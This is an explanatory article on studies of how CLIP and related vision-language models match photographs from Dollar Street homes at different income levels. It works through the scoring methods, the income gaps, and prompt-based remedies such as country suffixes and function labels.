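# Rada Mihalcea and colleagues on how vision-language models perform across income levels

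## The question, the photographs and the scoring method

Vision-language models are AI systems that learn from images paired with text and can then judge how well a picture and a phrase match. Training one takes so much data and computing power that only a few organisations can afford it, yet people all over the world use these models. In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) asked whether they work for everyone. They tested CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, on photographs of household objects and activities from homes at very different incomes. CLIP matched photographs from poorer homes to their correct labels less well than those from richer homes. This was true of most of the objects and activities that the team could compare across all income groups.

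All three authors were at the University of Michigan. Joan Nwatu, a doctoral student, and Oana Ignat, then a postdoctoral researcher, contributed equally to the paper. Rada Mihalcea, a professor of computer science, initiated and supervised the work. They presented the paper at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing, in Singapore in December 2023. Two follow-up papers look for remedies. In *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (2024), Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea changed the text that goes into the model. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) describes objects by what they are for.

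The researchers chose CLIP partly because so many other systems use it. OpenAI, for instance, used it in building the image generator DALL-E. In the University of Michigan's news release about the study, *Biases in large image-text AI model favor wealthier, Western perspectives*, Nwatu said that software using CLIP to filter out mislabelled images could discard correctly labelled ones from lower-income homes.

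### Earlier tests

Four years earlier, DeVries, Misra and colleagues at Facebook AI Research had tried something similar in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019). They tested six object-recognition systems, programs that name what is in a picture. Five were commercial cloud services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and the sixth was a model trained only on public data. The photographs came from an early version of Dollar Street, the collection that the Michigan team would also use, which then covered 264 homes in 54 countries. After dropping abstract classes such as "most loved item", the Facebook team had 20,455 images in 117 of the original 135 classes.

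Human annotators looked at each system's top five guesses and decided whether any fitted the label. All the annotators lived in the United States, which the team thought made little difference. Accuracy was about 10% lower for photographs from households living on less than $50 a month than for those from households with more than $3,500. It was about 15 to 20 percentage points higher for photographs from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. One photograph shows soap in the home of a Nepalese household with an income of $288 a month, and all six systems labelled it as food.

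Rich homes are mostly in rich countries, so differences between countries might have fully explained the link between income and accuracy. To check, DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2,221 photographs from India alone, and accuracy still rose with income.

Later tests of this kind found wider gaps. In *The Dollar Street Dataset*, Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues tested seven older image classifiers on the version of the collection they released in 2022. Average accuracy rose from 18.0% in the lowest income quarter to 57.4% in the highest. The scoring method probably explains part of the difference from the 2019 result, because those classifiers had to choose a matching category from a fixed list of 1,000, whereas a human judge can accept a close answer.

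CLIP accepts any phrase as a label, so the Michigan team could compare each photograph directly with its own label. CLIP is also a component of other systems, which can inherit its weaknesses. Nwatu and colleagues believed they were the first to evaluate CLIP on more diverse data than the usual North American and Western European images, but Gustafson, Richards and colleagues at Meta AI had published a test on the same collection in April 2023. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* reported that CLIP's accuracy dropped by 25.7% from high to low incomes. The Meta team started from a photograph and checked whether the right label was among CLIP's top five. The Michigan team also worked in the other direction, starting from a label and checking which photographs CLIP matched to it.

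### Dollar Street

Dollar Street is a project of Gapminder, a Swedish foundation. Its photographers, some professional and some volunteer, spent up to a day in each home, photographing a long list of items such as the stove, the toothbrushes and the favourite shoes. Some homes had no internet access, so their belongings are unlikely to appear in a dataset scraped from the web. Families received no payment, though the photographer could leave a small gift such as a family portrait. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues prepared the version for machine learning, which has 38,479 images from 404 homes in 63 countries.

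Each image has one or more labels, which the collection calls topics, such as "toilet paper" or "get water". A topic often reflects how an object is used in that home. Where people use their hands in place of a toothbrush, a photograph of a hand may be labelled both "hand palm" and "toothbrush". Similarly, a clay pot may be labelled "refrigerator" if it is used as one.

Nwatu and colleagues counted 291 topics (the dataset's makers count 289) and removed nineteen as too subjective, leaving 272. The removed topics included "idols", "things I wish I had" and "next big thing you are planning to buy". One family planned to buy a couch and another a cow, so a model could not usefully be judged right or wrong on that last topic.

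The monthly income figure for each home, from $26.9 to $19,671, is an estimate of consumption. Gapminder's *How the Household’s Incomes on Dollar Street are calculated* explains the method. Each family reports its income and consumption to the photographer, and the total includes the value of food it grows for itself. If a figure looks wrong, Gapminder adjusts it against the photographs. For example, a family with a car cannot appear below $240 a month. Three people do not need three times the housing or electricity of one, so Gapminder divides the total by "adult equivalents" rather than the number of people. The head of the household counts as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each child as 0.3. Gapminder also adjusts for purchasing power, using 2011 rates, so that a dollar buys roughly the same amount of goods everywhere.

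A couple with one child therefore counts as 1.8 adults. If they consume $360 a month (an invented figure), the recorded amount is $200, whereas dividing by three would give $120.

Gapminder warns that a family's true income could easily be 25% higher or lower, and that the estimates are shakier still for poor households. The $200 family might really be at $150 or at $250. That matters for the next step, because the Michigan team sorted the images by household income and cut them into four groups of about equal size, the income quartiles:

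| Income quartile | Monthly income, per adult equivalent |
|---|---|
| poor | $26.9 to $195.0 |
| low-mid | $195.4 to $685.0 |
| up-mid | $694.0 to $1,998.0 |
| rich | $2,001.0 to $19,671.0 |

(The team's second paper gives the upper limit of the poor quartile as $95.0, which is a misprint.) Images from the first two quartiles are called "lower-income images" and the rest "higher-income images". The quartiles divide the photographs into equal parts, not the world's population, and "rich" includes many ordinary households in Western Europe and North America.

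The collection's images come from only 404 homes, and pictures from one home share the same walls, light and photographer, so they are far from independent observations. Some countries have only one or two homes. All 45 Canadian images come from a single household, so any result for Canada describes only that household. The images are also unevenly distributed across countries, with 4,704 from India and 407 from the median country.

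Income and geography are also correlated. Most of the European homes fall in the up-mid and rich quartiles, while about half of the African homes fall in the lower two. Gustafson and colleagues, who used three income groups, counted 2,141 low-income images from Africa and none from Europe. Comparing poor homes with rich ones is therefore partly comparing Africa with Europe, which is why the 2019 check on Indian photographs is useful.

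Gustafson and colleagues asked annotators about the labels on some 14,000 of the images, and the annotators disagreed with 18.1% of them. When people from several countries reviewed the disputed images, disagreement reached 88.4% for "toilet paper" and 83.5% for "refrigerators". People from the region where a photograph was taken rejected its label about as often as outsiders did (49.1% against 46.8%), so unfamiliarity with other people's homes does not seem to explain the disagreement. If a photograph of grass is labelled "toilet paper", a low CLIP score could be a failure of the model, or it could correctly reflect what the English words mean. Nwatu and colleagues concede that CLIP can be expected to do poorly on some of these pictures, but they worry that a system that relies only on an object's standard appearance will keep leaving certain homes out.

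### How CLIP compares a picture with a phrase

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. In ViT-B/32, the version the Michigan team mainly used, each vector has 512 numbers.

To build CLIP at OpenAI, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet, as they describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. At each training step the model receives a batch of N images and their N texts, which gives N × N possible pairings, of which only N are real. Training adjusts both encoders together so that the vectors of a real pair point in similar directions and those of a false pair do not. OpenAI used a batch size of 32,768, so each step compared 32,768 real pairings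 with more than a billion false ones. CLIP learns a statistical link between the word "stove" and whatever pictures happened to appear beside it, without being given a definition of a stove.

The measure of "similar directions" is cosine similarity. For an image vector **v** and a text vector **t**,

cos(**v**, **t**) = (**v** · **t**) / (‖**v**‖ ‖**t**‖)

The top of the fraction is the first number in one vector times the first in the other, plus the second times the second, and so on. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96.

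### Alignment score and recall

The first of the team's two measures, the alignment score, is this cosine for a photograph and its own topic. The researchers put the topic into a short sentence, the prompt, such as "This is a photo of a toilet". CLIP works better with full sentences than with single words because the web captions it learned from are seldom one word long. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3% in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set, by using such a prompt. The text encoder converts the prompt into one vector, and the image encoder converts the photograph into another. The researchers average the scores within each income quartile to compare the quartiles.

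The University of Michigan published five photographs with the topic "refrigerator" and their scores, which give an idea of the scale. A wooden container on a dirt floor and plastic bags of fish hanging from a line, both from poor homes, score 0.20 and 0.21. Stoppered clay jugs from a low-mid home score 0.19. A white electric refrigerator from an up-mid home scores 0.26, and a full, brightly lit built-in one from a rich home scores 0.29.

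A score of 0.29 is high here, as these numbers are not percentages. The Michigan team justified using raw scores by citing LAION, a large public dataset of web images, whose creators had used human judgements to set the cut-off for a relevant label at 0.30. Even the built-in refrigerator scores below that cut-off, so it seems safer to compare the scores with one another than with any fixed threshold.

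An alignment score also leaves out the competition. Someone searching a photo collection for "refrigerator" sees the top of a ranking, and a picture that scores 0.20 will still appear there if everything else scores lower. Recall, the second measure, takes this into account. For one topic, the researchers:

1. score every image in the dataset against the topic's prompt, including images of other things;
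2. rank the images and keep the top N, where N is the number of true photographs of that topic;
3. count how many of those N images really belong to the topic, and divide by N.

A perfect ranking gets 100%. The list is as long as the number of true photographs, so the share of the list that is correct equals the share of true photographs found. Information retrieval specialists call this measure R-precision. Recall for one income quartile is the share of the topic's true photographs from that quartile that made the list. The researchers call the true photographs that made the list "recognized" and those that didn't "forgotten".

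In an invented example, a topic has 100 true photographs, 25 from each income quartile, so the list has 100 places. The top 100 images include 2 of the true photographs from poor homes, 9 from low-mid, 17 from up-mid and 22 from rich homes. The other 50 images show something else. Overall recall is 50%, which looks middling, but recall by quartile is 8%, 36%, 68% and 88%, so the model hardly works for poor homes.

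A photograph from a poor home can drop off the list because it scores low or because photographs from elsewhere score high. CLIP's alignment scores fall within a narrow range, so a difference of a few hundredths can be enough to push a photograph off.

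## How much worse CLIP does on images from poorer homes

### Alignment scores

Nwatu and colleagues measured the link between income and alignment score with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the images by income and by alignment score and measures how closely the two rankings agree (1 means perfect agreement, 0 no relation). The correlation was 0.35, which they call a moderate association. Squaring it gives about 0.12, so income accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in alignment rank, and many photographs from poor homes score higher than photographs from rich ones.

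The researchers also averaged the scores within each income quartile. They did this for ViT-B/32 and for two larger encoders, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and a ViT-G/14 trained on the LAION web images:

| Income quartile | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| poor | 0.233 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| low-mid | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.350 |
| up-mid | 0.257 | 0.295 | 0.363 |
| rich | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.363 |

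The poor quartile scores lowest with all three encoders. One of them learned from a different set of images, so the gap isn't due only to OpenAI's private training data. More than 60% of the rise in scores occurs between the poor and low-mid quartiles. Scores level off above up-mid, and with ViT-B/32 the rich quartile scores slightly lower than up-mid.

In a second grouping, with income ranges that widen as incomes rise, CLIP scored below 0.25 on about 75% of the images in the lowest range. The authors place around 20% of the world's population in that range. However, the four ViT-B/32 averages in the table have a mean of 0.249, so about half of the whole collection probably scores below 0.25.

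The table's scores can be compared between income groups for a single model, but not between models. ViT-G/14 gives poor homes 0.321, well above the 0.256 that ViT-B/32 gives rich ones, but that doesn't mean the bigger model has solved the problem. Training only rewards a model for scoring real pairs above false ones. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the order unchanged, so training doesn't fix the general level of the scores, and each encoder ends up with its own scale. *CLIPScore* (2021), which proposes grading image captions by CLIP's cosine, restricts its rescaling formula to ViT-B/32 for this reason, warning that a bigger version could have a different distribution of scores. Models that compare texts with texts have the same problem. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), a cut-off of 0.8 accepts 17.5% of the test pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another.

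Every income quartile scores below LAION's 0.30 cut-off for a relevant label with ViT-B/32 and above it with ViT-G/14, so the cut-off doesn't carry over from one encoder to another. The gap between poor and rich homes grows from 0.023 with the smallest encoder to 0.042 with the largest, but this doesn't show that bigger models are less fair, because their scores may be more spread out.

### Recall by topic and country

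The small differences in score come with large differences in recall. CLIP left 86.5% of the images in the poor quartile off the list for their own topic, and a smaller share at higher incomes.

Suppose that the scores in each quartile follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.025, and that a photograph needs a score of at least 0.26 to make the list (both figures are invented). About 45% of photographs from the up-mid quartile, which averages 0.257, would make the list, compared with 14% from the poor quartile, which averages 0.233.

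Dollar Street has 199 topics with images from all four income quartiles. In 137 of them (68.8%), CLIP's recall was higher in both the rich and up-mid quartiles than in either of the lower two. There are six possible pairs of quartiles that could rank highest, so if income made no difference, about one topic in six, or 33 of the 199, would show this pattern by chance.

The test says nothing about the size of the gap, which varies enormously. These are some of the 137 topics, with recall in per cent:

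| Topic | Poor | Low-mid | Up-mid | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toilet paper | 7.3 | 36.7 | 69.9 | 86.5 |
| wardrobe | 10.7 | 39.4 | 68.9 | 80.3 |
| stove/hob | 5.9 | 41.6 | 72.5 | 76.7 |
| shoes | 1.4 | 25.5 | 43.2 | 62.7 |
| get water | 2.0 | 8.3 | 21.9 | 13.7 |
| chickens | 60.5 | 63.6 | 75.0 | 66.7 |
| drinking social drink | 15.8 | 14.3 | 17.4 | 17.1 |

"Toilet paper" and "wardrobe" are among the ten topics on which recall varied most with income. Someone who tested CLIP only on wardrobes from rich homes would think it worked well. The gap between rich and poor homes is far smaller for chickens, which don't have improvised versions, and for social drinks it is too small to mean much. For some activities, such as "reading a book" and "cleaning floors", CLIP found none of the photographs from poor homes, though each of these results may be based on only a few photographs.

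The other 62 topics don't fit the pattern. CLIP did fairly well on "hairbrush" and badly on "drainage" at every income level, and for some topics recall was highest in the poor quartile. Whether CLIP does worse on images from poorer homes therefore depends on the object.

Recall was up to 40% higher in the ten best countries than in the ten worst. Seven of the ten worst were African countries with low average incomes. The ten best were in the Americas, Europe and Asia and mostly had high average incomes, with Guatemala as the exception. The data include so few homes from some countries that the exact ranking is not very reliable.

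### Do objects in poorer homes look more varied?

Nwatu and colleagues' main explanation is that the same topic takes more forms in poorer homes, where people have to improvise and fewer of their belongings are standard products. The photographs labelled "toilet paper" include grass, leaves, newspaper and water as well as toilet paper. Some of these labels are open to dispute, as the annotators' objections to "toilet paper" showed. The University of Michigan gives a milder example for "get water". A photo of a man scooping river water into a plastic bucket, from a home with $39 a month, scores 0.21, while one of hands filling a cup at a steel sink, from a home with $751 a month, scores 0.25.

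To test the explanation on more than a few pictures, the researchers borrowed an idea from work on word analogies. For each combination of topic, country and income level, such as toilets in poor Nigerian homes, they averaged the CLIP image vectors of all the photographs. Then, for each one, they found the ten other combinations whose average vectors were closest by cosine similarity.

Some of the matches were odd:

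- A toilet in poor Nigerian homes resembles a backyard in rich Chinese homes.
- A bed in poor Malawian homes resembles a wall in rich French homes.
- Washing clothes in poor Nigerian homes resembles doing dishes in rich Nepalese homes.

Finally, the researchers used a text-only model to compare each topic's name with the names of its ten visual neighbours. They counted a neighbour as a mismatch unless the cosine similarity between the two names was above 0.7. "Bed" and "wall", for example, are a mismatch even though their pictures look alike. In poor homes, 47% of neighbours were mismatches, compared with 33% in rich homes. The researchers conclude that topics look more diverse in poor homes. Their poster describes the difference as "14% higher", meaning 14 percentage points.

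That conclusion goes a little further than the test, which measures how easily one topic can be mistaken for another. Averaging removes the variety among toilets in poor Nigerian homes before the comparison starts. Even if those toilets were all identical pits in bare earth, their average could still be close to that of backyards. The team also compared photographs of toilets, backyards, beds and floors from Nigeria, Colombia and India, and found that those from poor homes tended to resemble one another and not those from rich homes. That seems to suggest sameness more than variety, perhaps because the same bare floor and dim light appear in many of the pictures.

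The vectors also come from CLIP itself. If CLIP is worse at telling things apart in poor homes, the nearest neighbours will be more mixed up, whatever the homes look like to a person. As with the cosine thresholds described earlier, the percentages would change with a different text model or a cut-off other than 0.7. This affects the comparison between poor and rich homes less, because both are judged by the same rule.

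Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues (2024) give better evidence that variety hurts recognition in *Embracing Diversity*. They measured how spread out the image vectors were within each ImageNet class and found that models recognised more spread-out classes less accurately. A single text vector usually represents the whole class, and it can't be close to all the images if they are widely scattered. CLIP correctly recognised 97.3% of typical pears but only 45.2% of peeled ones and 30.3% of puréed ones. It recognised 84.5% of typical foxes and 52.0% of Arctic foxes.

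The pears also suggest a simpler explanation. A puréed pear is hard to recognize because it looks unlike the usual picture of a pear, and it would still be hard to recognize if all puréed pears looked alike. Objects in poor homes may be difficult mainly because they differ from the pictures that usually appear with the word, and only partly because they differ from one another. The Michigan results fit both explanations. Which one is right affects the remedy, because a few extra descriptions might cover objects that are unusual in a consistent way but not objects that are different in every home.

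### High scores for the wrong reason

Some photographs from poor homes score well, but the researchers found another problem among these. CLIP behaves somewhat like a "bag of words" model, which treats a phrase as a loose collection of words and ignores how they fit together. For "get water", it gives a relatively high score to a photograph showing a lake or a puddle because water is visible, and whether anyone is getting water makes little difference to the score.

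Researchers usually test for this with swapped captions. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, a model has to choose between the correct caption and one about an orange triangle and a blue square. Both captions contain the same words, so a model that ignores their arrangement can't tell which is correct. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reproduced the earlier results and confirmed that CLIP has this weakness when it matches images with text. According to the title, the weakness does not occur within images alone or text alone.

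Average scores for poor homes may therefore overstate how well CLIP does, because puddles in the photographs raise some of them. But the same shortcut also raises the score of a kitchen with a glass of water on the table, so it is hard to say whether it narrows or widens the measured gap. Word matching may be one reason recall for "get water" is low even in rich homes, at 13.7%. Dollar Street also has topics such as "drinking water" and "pouring water", and CLIP can rank their photographs as high for "get water" as the correct ones.

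### Is income the cause?

The results so far don't show that income itself causes the gap. In the Meta team's three income groups, about 56% of the low-income images come from Africa, compared with about 6% of the high-income ones, so the averages would look much the same if CLIP did badly on African homes at every income.

The check by DeVries and colleagues in India is the best evidence that income matters within a country, but it covered only one country and tested older systems. Nwatu and colleagues report no such check for CLIP. They could have compared poor and rich homes within each country, or fitted a single model with both income and country, allowing for the many pictures that come from the same home.

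*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports gaps of 29 to 33 percentage points between income groups on Dollar Street, but only about 5 points between world regions for its smallest models on GeoDE, a geographically diverse collection of object photographs. This would fit the view of Dollar Street's creators that homes differ more by income than by country. But the comparison is imperfect because the two collections contain different objects, and GeoDE relies on crowd-sourced photographs, which probably include few very poor homes.

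Photographic conditions are a further complication. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues studied how the difficult pictures differ from others in *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, the peer-reviewed version of their April 2023 preprint. Annotators compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street images with three typical images of the same class and marked which of sixteen factors made it different, such as pose, background, colour, texture or lighting. They marked 3.2 factors per image on average. The "typical" images were mostly those that the image classifier ResNet-50 had recognised with the most confidence, so the annotators were mostly recording differences from images that one model already recognised easily.

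Most factors turned up about equally often at all incomes. Texture was the exception. Annotators ticked it for 10.2% of low-income images, 4.2% of middle-income ones and 2.0% of high-income ones. (By region it was 7.8% in Africa and 2% in Europe.) The team then calculated an error ratio for each factor X:

(P(X given an error) − P(X)) / P(X)

A ratio of 0 means that a factor is as common among the model's mistakes as among all images, and a ratio of 1 means that it is twice as common. For CLIP's mistakes overall, the ratio was 0.88 for texture, 0.76 for occlusion (something blocking the view of the object) and 0.73 for small size. The factors most associated with mistakes were texture (1.7), occlusion and darker lighting among low-income images, and small object size among high-income images.

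The factors also helped predict which classes had the largest gaps. Roofs, ceilings, diapers, radios and floors differed most between low and high incomes, while pens and phones hardly differed. From high to low incomes, accuracy fell three times as much in the quarter of classes that varied most as in the quarter that varied least. This supports the Michigan team's general idea that appearance matters, using human judgements instead of the CLIP vectors used in the team's own test.

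Two simpler explanations for the gap had little support. Image resolution had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.05). The number of training images per class had only a weak one (below 0.25) for models trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled collection. This second check did not include CLIP, whose training data has no such classes. The gap is not unique to CLIP, since most of the other models that Gustafson and colleagues tested, with different designs and training methods, lost about as much accuracy at lower incomes.

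Gustafson and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is "inherently not causal". A photograph might be dark because the home has no electric light. In that case poverty lowers the score partly through darkness, and correcting for darkness would hide some of the real effect. The photograph might also be dark because the photographer visited in the evening, which has nothing to do with the household. The annotations can't distinguish these cases. A better exposure might help in both, but it wouldn't help CLIP match a clay pot to the label "refrigerator".

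Texture can explain only part of the gap. If a texture mark appears on 10.2% of low-income images and has an error ratio of 1.7, it appears on at most about 28% of CLIP's mistakes on those images.

The closest thing to an experiment in the Meta study compared the standard version of ResNet-50, rather than CLIP, with one trained to rely less on texture. Accuracy on low-income images marked for texture rose from 25.2% to 29.3%, and on African images marked this way from 18.6% to 21.6%. Over all images it rose from 32.2% to 33.0%. Since the marked images are about a tenth of the low-income group, a gain of 4.1 points on them alone would raise the whole group's accuracy by only about 0.4 points.

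## Raising performance by changing prompts and labels

In *Uplifting Lower-Income Data*, which they presented at the NAACL conference in 2025, Nwatu and colleagues changed the prompt but not the model. They translated the prompt into a local language, added the name of a country, or added a phrase about wealth, such as "from a poor country".

Their main model, NLLB-CLIP-SigLIP, accepts prompts in 201 languages. It combines the image encoder of SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, with the text encoder of NLLB, a translation model. With default English prompts, it had the familiar income gap, with a recall of 22.4% for the poor quartile and 43.6% for the rich one.

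### Translating the prompt

The researchers machine-translated the prompts into the most widely used language other than English in each of 59 countries. Thirty-nine of these countries had lower-income images. On those images, the translated prompts did worse than the English ones in 35 countries, and average recall fell from 30.3% to 26.9%. The four exceptions were Burkina Faso (French), Nigeria (Hausa), Pakistan (Urdu) and Tanzania (Swahili), and none gained more than 1.5 points.

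Bad translation is part of the reason. The paper's French example for "get water" begins "C'est une photo de la obtenir", which is ungrammatical. Recall for poor homes fell most with Mongolian, Ewe and Oromo, which the translator handles badly. But French and Portuguese, which it handles best, also did slightly worse than English at every income level, so better translation might only bring the other languages level with English. The researchers also sometimes chose a poor "local" language, such as French for Burundi, where most people speak Kirundi at home.

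In 24 of the 39 countries, at least one of the 28 languages tested beat English, though it was rarely the country's own language. With 28 languages tried per country, some of those wins are probably due to chance.

### Adding the name of a country

Country suffixes did much better. They raised recall for lower-income images in 38 of 42 countries, and the average rose from 29.5% to 41.2%. Cameroon went from 30.6% to 50.8%, while Serbia barely moved. Recall fell in Bolivia, Brazil, Jordan and the United States. The researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's CLIP on 39 of the countries, and there the average rose even more, from 25.4% to 45.0%. (The main model's average for the same 39 was 41.6%.)

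Nwatu and colleagues don't state which suffix these averages refer to. They tried the names of all 63 countries on every image, so the figure for Cameroon could be for the suffix "from Cameroon" or for whichever country name worked best. Picking the best name afterwards would inflate the result. They seem to have used each country's own name, because recall for Brazil fell from 33.9% to 31.9%, and at least one of the 63 names would probably have beaten the default prompt.

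If so, the 41.2% applies to a search in which the user already knows where the pictures come from. Someone searching a worldwide collection has to choose one prompt for all the pictures. The next table shows recall in that case. The first row gives recall in per cent with the default prompt, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. The country groups are the World Bank's income classes.

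| Text added to the prompt | Poor | Low-mid | Up-mid | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (recall) | 22.4 | 35.9 | 45.6 | 43.6 |
| a low-income country | +9.7 | −5.3 | −20.6 | −22.5 |
| a lower-middle-income country | +4.2 | −4.3 | −15.3 | −16.9 |
| an upper-middle-income country | +2.4 | −3.7 | −12.9 | −14.7 |
| a high-income country | −2.1 | −4.4 | −6.6 | −5.6 |
| a phrase meaning "poor" | +7.2 | −2.0 | −13.1 | −15.7 |
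| a phrase meaning "rich" | +2.9 | −1.5 | −8.1 | −6.6 |
| a neutral phrase | +1.5 | −1.7 | −6.9 | −5.2 |

Naming a low-income country such as Burundi raises recall for poor homes to about 32% and lowers it for rich homes to about 21%, reversing the gap. (The paper's summary gives 31.2% for poor homes, but the figures in its appendix average 32.1%, probably because two digits were swapped.) Average recall over the four quartiles falls from about 37% to 27%. Recall falls even in the low-mid quartile, which contains all the lower-income images from Brazil, Jordan and the United States. That may be why those countries did badly, but it can't be the only reason, because Vietnam has no images from the poor quartile either and gained a lot.

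The gains were concentrated in Africa, where African suffixes raised recall by an average of 15.7 points for lower-income images from the poorest countries. In Asia and the Americas, suffixes from the same continent made little difference or lowered recall. Weighted by the number of countries, the average gain from a same-continent suffix was roughly 5 points, less than half the 11.7 points that the country's own name seems to have added. Most of the benefit therefore appears to depend on naming the exact country.

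### What the extra words do

Prompts with phrases meaning "poor" gave the best recall for lower-income images in 26 of 42 countries, ahead of the default prompt and of prompts with phrases that were neutral or meant "rich". Average recall rose only slightly, from 29.5% to 31.7%, but the gain was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

Even phrases meaning "rich" raised recall for the poor quartile, by 2.9 points, and neutral ones such as "from a home" raised it by 1.5. The researchers think that almost any addition moves the model away from its default representation of an object, which comes from richer homes. Adding "from a rich country" also lowered recall for rich homes, which fits this explanation. If the model had matched images to the phrase's meaning, those pictures should have ranked higher.

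The small gains are uncertain. Across countries, neither the "rich" nor the neutral phrases differed significantly from the default on lower-income images. The published changes for each group of countries also appear to be measured against the default recall of the whole income quartile, because subtracting the change from the new recall gives 22.4% for all three groups of poor homes. Some of the apparent gain could therefore be a difference between the groups that existed without any suffix. Comparing one phrase with another avoids this problem, since the images and the baseline are the same. For poor homes, "poor" beats neutral by 5.7 points, so the meaning of the word matters, and the extra words themselves probably explain a smaller part of the gain.

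A country name may also work by helping the model find pictures that look as if they come from that place, whatever object they show. An earlier study, *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues, 2024), allows a rough check. It also added country names to CLIP's prompts for Dollar Street, but CLIP classified each photograph into one of 95 object classes. With the same ViT-B/32 encoder, accuracy rose by 1.5 points for Africa and 1.1 for Asia, and fell by 1.6 for Europe.

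Those gains are much smaller than the increase of almost 20 points in the Michigan team's recall test for CLIP. The two studies used different images and measures, but I would not expect those differences alone to explain the gap.

A simpler explanation is that the two tests compare scores differently. When CLIP chooses among classes for one photograph, every candidate prompt contains "in Burundi", so the country name adds about the same amount to each score and largely cancels out. In a recall test, CLIP ranks many photographs against one prompt, so "from Burundi" raises the score of any picture that looks Burundian.

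Recognising places can't fully explain the effect of country suffixes, however. Adding African country names to prompts lowered recall for higher-income African images by 5.4 points, so the model seems to associate those names with poverty. A user who adds "from Kenya" to find Kenyan kitchens may get mostly kitchens in poor homes.

Buettner and colleagues also asked GPT-3, a language model, how each object tends to look in each country, and put the answers into the prompts. Roofs might be "thatched", for example, and cutlery made of bamboo. Together with the country names, these descriptions raised ViT-B/32's overall accuracy from 51.7% to 52.8%.

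They gained more by training the prompt. This method replaces the prompt's opening words with vectors that an algorithm adjusts using labelled photographs, while CLIP stays unchanged. The team used only European photographs, 16 per class, and added a penalty that kept each class close to GPT-3's descriptions for 49 countries outside Europe. Compared with the best earlier method of this kind, accuracy outside Europe rose by 2.4 points for low-income homes, 1.5 for middle-income homes and 0.7 for high-income homes. Accuracy can evidently rise for poorer homes without falling for richer ones, though it was still 46.8% for low-income homes and 73.3% for high-income homes.

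### Describing objects by what they are for

Adding a suffix to a prompt doesn't change the object's name, and the name may be the problem. In *Culture Affordance Atlas* (AAAI 2026), Nwatu, Ignat, Mihalcea and Longju Bai, also at Michigan, relabeled Dollar Street by function. "Affordance" is a psychology term for what an object allows a person to do. People everywhere sleep, cook and wash, but they use different things to do it.

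One photograph shows a straw mat in a Malawian home with an income of $39 a month. Its Dollar Street topic is "bed". The relabelling went as follows:

1. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote a sentence on what each topic is for, without seeing any photograph. The researchers gave it "A bed is an object that provides a place to sleep" as the example to follow. Removing the topic's name leaves the function label, "object that provides a place to sleep".
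2. LLaVA, a model that can describe pictures, wrote a caption for the photograph.
3. A GPT-4 model compared the caption with the function label and named the object that fitted both, in this case "straw mat".
4. The researchers spot-checked the object names and redid 1,458 of them by hand, including those that the models had left blank.

Three people in each of seven countries then looked at 30 photographs and answered whether the function label described each one, and 90% of the answers were yes. They did not check the object names, such as "straw mat", which came from AI models, with corrections by the researchers.

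The atlas built from these labels has 367 pairs of object and function, each with at least one published source, mostly ethnographic. Charcoal appears both as cooking fuel and, in a Malawian home, as a tool for cleaning teeth. The researchers searched for the 100 objects that appeared least often in the atlas in the class lists of seven image datasets, including ImageNet and Dollar Street itself. Thirty-four were missing from all seven lists, including the charpai (a South Asian woven bed), the jerrycan and the clay stove.

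That number depends a good deal on wording. A dataset may include many clay stoves under the class "stove", and the appendix suggests "perfume" as another name for the missing "fragrance". The 34 also include bladeless fans and laundry pods, whose absence is little evidence that the poor are neglected.

### Results with function labels

The researchers compared function prompts, such as "This is a photo of an object that provides a place to sleep", with the usual topic prompts. For each of 270 topics, they subtracted CLIP's recall on lower-income images from its recall on higher-income ones. Function prompts narrowed this gap by a median of 6 percentage points in CLIP and 11 in SigLIP 2, a newer model. CLIP's alignment scores also rose half as steeply with income under function prompts as under topic prompts.

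The changed prompts retrieved some photographs that the topic prompt had missed. For "get water", a prompt about access to drinking water found pictures from homes in Burundi, Malawi, Myanmar and Colombia with incomes between $40 and $143.

However, overall recall fell. Some of the errors occurred because CLIP tends to match individual words. The prompt for "dishwasher" described an object that "cleans dishes and utensils", and CLIP retrieved images of cooking utensils, a toothbrush and a hairbrush. For "toilet paper", the prompt mentioned cleaning oneself, and CLIP retrieved images of equipment for cleaning toilets.

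Combining the two kinds of label worked better. With prompts such as "A dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", alignment scores hardly changed with income (the slope was −0.0002, compared with 0.004 for topics alone). Recall improved markedly in the lower quartiles and fell slightly in the higher ones. The researchers write that these prompts "eliminate performance disparities", which is true of the average scores, but some differences in recall between quartiles remained.

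### Is the model wrong, or the label?

The most serious objection to this line of work is that some low scores may be correct, because the label doesn't fit the picture. This objection applies to the original gap as well as to the remedies. When adding the suffixes "from Liberia" and "from Cameroon" to "toilet paper" brought up pictures of leaves, the researchers counted that as a success, but someone who wanted pictures of toilet paper would count it as a mistake.

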